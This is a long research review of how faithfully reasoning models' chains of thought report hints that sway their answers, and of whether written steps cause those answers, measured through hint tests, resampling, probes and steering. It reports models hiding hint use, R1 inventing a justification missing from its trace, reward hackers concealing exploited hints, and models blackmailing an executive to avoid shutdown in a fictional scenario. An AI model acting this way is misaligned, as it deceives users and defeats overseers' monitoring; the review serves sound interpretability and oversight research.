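3. Young keeps the case only if the model changed its answer and the new answer is the hinted one. These are the influenced cases.
4. A classifier reads the trace from the hinted run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

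The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the traces for 30 of those 40 acknowledge it, the rate is 75%. The other 60 traces are excluded, even if they acknowledge the hint.

The third step is needed because a model that ignored a hint has no influence to report. The step is imperfect because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time, while their hints typically changed 10% to 30% of answers. Only some of these chance switches will land on the hinted option, but those that do look like unfaithful cases even though the hint didn't cause them. The test therefore somewhat understates faithfulness when a hint is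 weak.

### Reasoning models against ordinary models

In a paper that first appeared in January 2025, Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In one condition, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, D. When this made R1 switch to D, R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, did so 7% of the time. The rate was 68% for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and 47% for QwQ-32B-Preview, while the highest rate among the ordinary models was 13%. A response counted only if a judge model found that it attributed the switch to the professor, so repeating the hint was not enough.

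R1 acknowledged other cues less often than it acknowledged the professor. Chua and Evans put a black square next to the correct option in a series of worked examples, then next to a wrong option in the real question. R1 acknowledged the square in 25% of the cases where it switched its answer. It acknowledged a long argument for a wrong option in 34% of switches. When the researchers inserted an answer into R1's own earlier turn and asked it to reconsider, it acknowledged that answer in 6%. After a user said "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model they tested acknowledged the challenge in close to zero percent of switches.

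A model that writes more has more chances to mention a hint, including hints that had no effect on it. Chua and Evans therefore also computed an F1 score, which penalises such over-reporting, and the reasoning models still scored higher.

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the gap. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning, and it may give a clean argument a higher score than an admission that a professor's opinion determined the answer. They had no access to the real reward models, so they prompted GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to those that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, because a prompted GPT-4o may score responses differently from a reward model trained on human ratings. The explanation fits most of R1's training, in which the reward depended mainly on correctness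 and the helpfulness model did not score the trace. It fits less well with the safety model, which scored the trace as well.

### Lower and higher figures for R1

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported much lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six types of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, R1 acknowledged it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, and the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. Training with rewards for correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases, which suggests that reading traces is not a reliable way to catch reward hacking.

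Young tested whether other open models behaved this way. Twelve models from nine families each answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, gpt-oss-120b 84.9%, Olmo 3.1 32B Think 81.0% and QwQ-32B 56.3%.

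The number of parameters each model uses per token accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, and QwQ-32B and Olmo 3.1, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 25 points apart. Young concludes that training method matters more than scale. The results do show that size matters little, but they can't show that training method caused the differences, because the models also differ in data, architecture and developer.

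| Study | Hints | What counts as acknowledging the hint | R1's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | professor's opinion | the response attributes the switch to the hint | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | six types | a Claude judge's decision | 39% |
| Young | five types with text | Claude Sonnet 4 finds that the trace relies on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, second method | the same traces | the trace contains a listed phrase, or a panel of models finds that it relies on the hint | 94.8% |

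Young's main figure for R1 is 36 points above Chen and colleagues', for at least three reasons. First, Young's hints were more explicit, and a model may be more likely to mention a blunt hint. The professor in Young's hints is an expert in the subject who calls the answer well established, and the hint about grading is in plain English, where Chen and colleagues used a snippet of Python code. Second, the studies tested different versions of R1. Young lists the version as R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, after Chen and colleagues had published. Third, the judges followed different instructions, and Young describes the newer criterion as broader.

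The averaging method also affects the score. Young's 74.8% counts every influenced case equally, so hints that changed more answers carry more weight. Weighting the five hint types equally lowers R1's score to 66.6%. Nobody has published an experiment that varies the wording, the model version and the judge one at a time, so the 36-point difference can't be divided among them. The judge could account for a large share, since changing the scoring method changed R1's score by 20 points in Young's data.

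### One set of traces, three scores

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 influenced cases in three ways. The first was a program that searched each trace for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had a panel of three language models vote on the traces with no match. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and decided whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace relied on it to reach the answer.

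Claude Sonnet 4 classified 7,161 of the 10,276 traces (69.7%) as faithful. The search followed by the panel classified 82.6% as faithful. Young gives 74.4% for the search alone, but that number is doubtful because the paper's results for the individual hint types average about 82%.

The methods disagreed most about the professor. Of the 2,034 cases in which a professor's opinion changed the answer, the search and panel counted 97.3% as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel found the trace faithful, and in just 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The two methods gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time, which sounds like moderate agreement until one works out how often they would agree by chance. Given how often each method says "faithful", that is 53.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share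 of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

In most of the disputed traces, the model notes that the professor chose B, works through the chemistry, and reports reaching B as well. The word search counts such a trace as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the derivation appears independent. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is closer to the truth under the definition above, because the model chose a different answer in the baseline run, which didn't mention a professor, and the trace presents the new answer as the model's own work. The looser count may be more useful for monitoring, since it measures how often a reader would learn that the model had taken note of the professor at all.

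Neither method had human labels to check against, and both sometimes judged only part of a trace. The panel read at most 4,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4 read at most 8,000, with the middle cut from longer traces. Olmo-3-7B's median trace was 3,818 tokens, perhaps 15,000 characters, so the judges often saw less than half of that model's text. Other evidence suggests that judges make frequent mistakes. When Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b as a judge in a similar test, it agreed with their annotations 80% of the time.

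Changing the scoring method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with 98.9% under the search and panel, but seventh with 68.3% under Claude Sonnet 4. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rose from ninth to third. Young recommends that researchers publish a range from at least two methods, along with the judge's full prompt. Running the second judge on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, so expense is not a good reason to use only one.

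### Results by type of hint

| Hint | What the prompt added | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | a tag attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
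| Grader | the automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A sixth hint moved the target option to the top of the list. It influenced only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the faithfulness rates because it added no text for a trace to acknowledge.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the two hints that apply social pressure, a professor's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer, scored lowest. Young had expected the subtle metadata and grader hints to score lowest. Young suggests that admitting deference conflicts with a trained habit of independent reasoning, while safety training teaches models to flag things like stolen answers and exploited graders. The results from the search and the panel don't support this explanation, since the professor's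 opinion scored highest in both.

The wording of the hints offers a simpler explanation. The consistency hint told the model that it "should reason independently", and the unethical hint told it to use the stolen answer. A model that followed these instructions would write an independent-looking derivation when given the consistency hint and openly cite the stolen answer when given the unethical one. This may also explain why Young's results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to report hints from illicit sources. Swapping the two instructions could test this explanation.

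A single model's acknowledgment rate also varies widely with the kind of influence, which an overall score doesn't show. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the professor in 24.2% of influenced cases and the grader in 96.4%. R1 ranged from 31.0% on consistency to 87.8% on the stolen answer key. Someone reading R1's traces for a particular kind of influence would learn more from a test of that influence than from the average.

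### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Users often see only the final answer, so it matters whether the answer also mentions the hint. Young searched traces and answers separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized". Across the twelve models, about 87.5% of traces and about 28.6% of answers contained a keyword. The figures were 95.5% and 72.5% for R1, and 93.0% and zero for gpt-oss-120b.

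In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) sorted 10,506 influenced cases by where the keywords appeared. They appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. A monitor that reads only answers would therefore miss the keywords in most of the cases where the trace contains them.

*Lie to Me* calls this pattern systematic suppression, which implies that the models hold something back. For gpt-oss-120b, at least, the answer format is a more ordinary explanation. The system prompt told every model to give its final answer "as a single letter", and gpt-oss-120b usually did, which left no room to mention the hint. R1 and Qwen3.5-27B often added an explanation that the prompt hadn't asked for, where they could mention the hint, so they may have scored higher partly because they followed the format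 less closely.

The keywords themselves widen the gap because the lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". These words are likely to appear somewhere in a trace of several thousand tokens, whether or not the model is discussing the hint, and unlikely to appear in a one-letter answer.

Young also read more than 60 cases by hand, and some are harder to excuse. In one, R1 followed a stolen answer key to a wrong option about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. In its trace, R1 had recognised that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. Its answer then gave a new argument, absent from the trace, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine and so have fewer mineral deposits on their catheters. This justification was fabricated, and a user who saw only the answer could not tell. Young also cites a gpt-oss-120b trace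 as direct evidence of planned concealment. In it, the model decides not to call option D false "to avoid confusion", but that sentence is about the option and does not mention hiding the hint.

"Omission from the answer" describes the 55.4% more accurately than "suppression" does. "Suppression" fits the catheter case, but Young doesn't count similar cases and says that most of the answers are bare letters in the models with the widest gaps. Asking each model to explain its answer in a few sentences and repeating the count would show how much of the gap remains.

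### Hints that agree with the model

Young's hints always pointed to wrong answers, and the test discards every case where the answer stays the same. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept those cases. They gave R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch, and added a hint that the answer was A. The hint was helpful in the 146 puzzles where A was correct and harmful in the other 299. It came in a weak form, as a user's tentative opinion, and a strong form, as a line formatted like a developer's note saying the correct answer was A.

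R1 mentioned the strong hint in 283 of the 299 puzzles where it was wrong (94.6%) and in 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%). For the weak hint, the figures were 29.8% and 4%. The strong hint changed a correct answer to A in 31 cases, and R1 acknowledged the hint in 30 of them. R1 would therefore have looked almost perfectly faithful by the usual hint test.

When the hint was right, R1 may have solved the puzzle by itself, in which case the hint had no influence to report. This is quite plausible, because R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without any hint. Cornish and Rogers reply to this objection that the model still had to choose to ignore the hint, and that a faithful trace would include the choice. But leaving a hint unused probably doesn't involve a choice, and no model could meet a standard that required it to list everything it didn't use.

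Their evidence on double-checking is stronger. Without a hint, R1 rechecked its work or looked for alternative arrangements in about 62% of the puzzles. With a strong hint to the right answer, the figure fell to 45.2%, and with a strong hint to a wrong answer it rose to 99.7%. The helpful hint apparently caused R1 to stop sooner, and this effect almost never appears in the traces. However, the hint influenced the amount of checking, not the answer. The asymmetry also has an innocent explanation, since only a hint that contradicts the model's derivation creates a conflict to resolve in writing.

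These results may describe a distilled model rather than R1 itself. Cornish and Rogers ran the model on their own hardware through Ollama, which offers both the full model and the distilled ones under R1's name, and their paper doesn't give a size. They also limited the context to 4,096 tokens.

### Unfaithfulness without a planted hint

People rarely include an answer key in a prompt, so hint tests don't show how often traces are misleading in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", about things like release dates and locations. One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. They sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models.

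Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one of the clearest examples. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents and again answered no. Each trace is plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the fault only by comparing the two.

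The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across that whole group of questions, and its errors on the pair went in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, R1 on 0.37% (about 18 pairs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04% (two pairs).

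R1's 0.37% is a share of all the paired questions, while the quarter of cases it failed to acknowledge in Young's study is a share of only the runs in which a hint influenced its answer. R1 followed Young's written hints in 1,193 of about 2,490 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no proper acknowledgement in roughly 300 of those, or 12% of all the runs. That is still about 30 times the rate for the paired questions. Planted hints introduce influences that ordinary questions mostly lack, and the strict conditions used by Arcuschin and colleagues will also miss milder cases.

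It is less certain why this happens than how often it does. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, so its reasoning could be faithful both times but start from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of a model's lean towards yes or no in its internal activity before it began to reason. They also found that, on hard maths questions, models sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step, which they presented as sound but classified as illogical when asked about it separately.

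### Whether a faithful trace has to mention the hint

Some researchers draw sweeping conclusions from results like these. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, and challenges that assumption. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should by default study a model's hidden states instead of the text it writes.

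Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation spreads across billions of parameters, so any description a few paragraphs long has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the process correctly. They offer three pieces of evidence, mostly from ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and report that the findings extend to larger models and reasoning models.

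The first comes from other tests of faithfulness. In one, researchers replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another method, which makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, found at least one step that affected the answer in at least half of the traces it could assess from Llama-3.2-3B. But these tests measure whether the trace affects the answer, while the hint test measures whether the trace reports the hint. A made-up medical argument could lead the model to the hinted answer and still misrepresent why the model argued for it. The results show that traces can affect the answer, but they don't rule out that the traces omit its cause.

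Their second argument relies on repeated sampling. If a model mentions the hint in some attempts and not in others, they reason, its silence in any one attempt may be a matter of compression. They define faithful@k as the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With n sampled traces that followed the hint, c of which mention it, the estimate for each question is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

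C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples hardly helped.

This measure makes the model look more faithful than its individual traces are. If 2 traces out of 20 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is 76%, though no single trace is more informative. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the score doesn't rise for every hint, so it does distinguish hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints that it almost never does. But someone reading one trace doesn't benefit from what the model might have written in others. A monitoring system could sample several traces for each important decision, using several times as much compute.

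The third piece of evidence is that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't include it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that the hint biases many small choices as the model writes, such as which fact to recall or when to stop checking. The resulting argument looks sincere and has no single false step, which makes the influence hard to find by looking for logical errors. According to the post, this mechanism also limits the danger, because such nudges might produce some harmful behaviour but wouldn't support a complicated scheme.

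Part of the dispute is over the definition of faithfulness. If it means reporting what influenced the answer, a trace that omits the factor that changed the answer is unfaithful, even if it is described as merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting something is different from giving a false account, and most hint tests don't distinguish the two. R1's argument about catheters reflects much worse on a model than a trace that doesn't mention a professor.

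METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether the trace contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. Its experiments suggest that it might. METR proposes treating the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning, and considers complete faithfulness unnecessary for most safety analyses.

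If that is right, the usual hints may be close to a worst case for faithfulness, because a model can copy a letter without working anything out. *Unspoken Hints* tested this by giving some hints as bare answers and others as arithmetic expressions the model had to evaluate. Models often used the bare answers without mentioning them but frequently mentioned the expressions. A multi-step plan to deceive a user would presumably be more like the expressions, although multiple-choice questions alone can't establish that.

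## Causal role: whether the written steps produce the answer

If a model uses its trace as a scratchpad, as METR proposes, changing the trace should change the answer. A trace's effect on the answer is separate from its faithfulness, because a trace that omits a hint can still produce the answer, and one that reads like a complete solution may have had no effect.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed that a reasoning trace can change a model's answer without the model honestly reporting that influence. They asked three open-weight models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each of which almost always included a particular item (here, Einstein). They then inserted a sentence into the trace with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason that was either absurd, such as hatred of humans,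 or mild, such as pseudo-scientists having co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Lists with the item, no insertion | After the absurd reason | After the mild reason | Admitted the absurd reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
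| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The admission rates may be somewhat too low, especially for R1. Hao and colleagues report asking follow-up questions about all 30,000 altered runs, which would include runs where the model had kept the item and had nothing to admit. The effect on the lists is large enough to show that text in a trace can control an answer. But an order to leave out Einstein is much more direct than an ordinary reasoning step, so other experiments are needed to test whether a model's own steps affect its answers.

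### Removing the trace

The simplest experiment is to stop the model from writing a trace. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this by filling in the trace with one sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for R1 and about 10 points for three distilled models. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, R1 did only marginally worse without its trace.

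*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes the same trick with a distilled Qwen model. On one set of competition problems with a 700-token limit, the model scored 51.3 without a reasoning trace and 28.9 with one. This result is mostly about efficiency, since a model that uses its 700 tokens on a trace may never reach an answer.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the trace, they still told the models to "reason step by step" on maths problems, so a model could do its working in the answer. R1's 5-point loss therefore reflects replacing a long trace with an ordinary worked solution, and it probably understates how much R1 depends on written reasoning.

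### Corrupting a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put mistakes into a model's reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed a number or inserted a confident assertion of a wrong option.

The main model tested was Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary assistant from Google that reasons in steps when prompted. After a corrupted step, it gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school maths), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so corrupted steps led to wrong answers more often on the benchmarks where the model was already less accurate.

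Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The 0.8% looks too small given their own results. On the multi-step arithmetic task, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while edits to the wording did so at most about 24% of the time.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled R1 model, followed the inserted errors less often, and its results varied less with difficulty. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the distilled models were not trained with R1's reinforcement learning.

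When a model gets the right answer despite an altered step, its written reasoning may still have produced that answer. Jia and Mu describe Gemma as bypassing the altered step in 94.5% of GSM8K continuations. But the model kept writing after the edit, and the new text may have contained the calculation that produced the answer. The experiment shows that one bad step didn't determine the answer, not that the written reasoning had no effect.

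### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step contributes. They interrupt the trace after a step, add "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. They repeat this with small random changes to the numbers in the step, in the steps before it, or in both. This gives two differences and a score:

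necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose a step double-checks a sum. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94. If they are altered, keeping the check intact raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. The score is the average of the two changes, (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. A test of necessity alone would miss that the model can use the check, because the check was redundant in the original trace.

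Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of at most 0.005 "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Important and decorative steps were mixed throughout the traces, and some self-checks were decorative.

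In a further experiment, they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened trace. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the deleted steps when it has the others, but weaker evidence that it could have reached the answer without writing them, because the remaining steps may state results that the deleted ones helped to produce.

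The score also measures plans poorly. A sentence such as "let's try factoring" contains no number to alter, and it will hardly change an answer the model must give immediately, because it affects the answer through the later steps it leads to.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Resampling captures those later effects. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, with an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the trace and its answer 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something new there. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the answers:

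importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if replacing the sentence does not change the distribution of answers.

Which sentences seemed to matter depended on the method. Calculations had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence. When they let the model continue, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than calculations. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculation however it words the next sentence.

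One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works toward 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits. A sentence proposing to check the result another way could lead the model to 19, even though it would probably still answer 20 if forced to answer right after that sentence.

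Ten problems are too few to establish how often this happens, and the results depend on which problems were chosen. If a model always solves a problem, every sentence will have an importance near zero, whether or not the trace as a whole is necessary. Bogdan and colleagues also found that the sentences receiving the most attention from later text had larger effects under resampling, but the correlation was a modest 0.22.

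Another weakness of replacing one sentence is that the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They tested R1-0528 and three other open models in a fictional scenario where a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The experiment gives no support for reading statements such as "my survival takes precedence" as the motive, though it can't rule out a motive that operates without appearing in the text.

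Macar and colleagues also tested hand edits by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the traces. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces had effects close to zero. They often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point during resampling had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether.

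This is a problem for every experiment that edits a trace, including those of Jia and Mu and of Zhao and colleagues. If a model ignores an edit that it would never have written, the test underestimates how much the model relies on its own text. The test can also overestimate this reliance when the inserted text is effectively a command, as with the lists without Einstein. Resampling avoids the problem, but it requires thousands of generations per trace and can only test sentences the model is reasonably likely to write.

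Resampling also shows how an omitted hint can influence the answer through the text. Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with progressively more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added. Since the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the bias must have been in the sentences themselves, so the traces helped cause the answer even though they were unfaithful.

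### Reading the answer from activations

If a probe (a classifier trained on a model's activations) can predict the final answer long before the trace states one, the later text may not contribute to that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so the study used probes that combine the activations from all the tokens so far.

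They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer from part of a trace. One was to interrupt the model and force it to choose an option. The other was to have a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and identify the answer reached so far, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise over the trace. For example, the gap would be 0.4 if the probe's accuracy rose in a straight line from 60% to 100% while the reader's rose from 20% to 100%. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it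 was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text revealed the answer later than its activations did. Part of each gap arises because the reader could decline to answer, while the probe always had to pick an option.

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

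Their results on revision markers give more reason to trust the trace. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. R1 therefore reconsiders less when its answer is already stable, as expected if the reconsidering is genuine. However, individual reconsiderations didn't consistently coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

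R1's answer can still change after a probe predicts it with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the trace identified the version as Python 3, and both the trace and the probe switched answers. Stopping the trace early tests more directly whether the remaining text affects the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, similarly found that several families of reasoning model often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

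A probe that appears to read a model's decision may also just be reading the option the model is about to name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's activations must contain an option's name just before the model writes it. On synthetic puzzles, they probed Qwen3.5-4B right before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. When they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning trace switched on, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next mention. Their objection is a good reason to compare the two as a control, but it doesn't overturn Boppana and colleagues' result on MMLU.

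*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning traces contribute to the final answer. In nearly all the models it covers, the probability of the final answer rose as the researchers supplied more of the trace. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since the later parts of a trace often state the answer.

### Steering

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, worked with three distilled R1 models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They generated traces for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences by function. For backtracking, they averaged the activations at the backtracking sentences and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector:

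v = mean activation at backtracking sentences − mean activation overall

They then added this vector to the models' activations or subtracted it on 50 new tasks. Adding it made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way.

This shows that a direction in the activations controls how often the model writes such sentences. The experiment measured the share of text with each label, so it can't show whether the extra backtracking improved the answers or just made the model write "wait" more often.

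Zhao and colleagues used a steering vector to change whether a model uses a step. They built the vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then applied it to altered steps that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this made the model follow the error and get the answer wrong in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random vector. These figures are for the best layer, which makes the method look more effective, but the difference is large.

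Jia and Mu had much less success with Gemma-2-9B. In 11,556 steered generations, no single vector reliably changed whether the model followed a corrupted step, although a probe could predict whether it would. A combination of eight vectors reversed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error. The two experiments differ in the model, the vector and how the model gives its answer, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

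Steering can also bypass the written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on most of its tasks, probes could predict the model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, and that steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer. Sometimes the steered model wrote mostly correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the steering vector may only have made a particular answer word more likely, in which case the flipped answer is weak evidence of any earlier decision.

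### Why difficulty matters

The structure of a language model explains why written steps should matter more on some questions than on others. gpt-oss-120b produces each token in one pass through 36 layers. It can use the results of that pass when computing later tokens, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. The model therefore needs intermediate text when a question takes more consecutive steps than the layers can fit, but may not need it to recall a single fact.

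*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It concludes that when a task's steps have to happen in sequence, replacing the trace with unrelated text reduces any model to the accuracy possible without a trace, regardless of training. Few benchmark questions are so strictly sequential, but the synthetic puzzles used by Han and colleagues come close. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% of them right when it answered directly (chance level) and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning.

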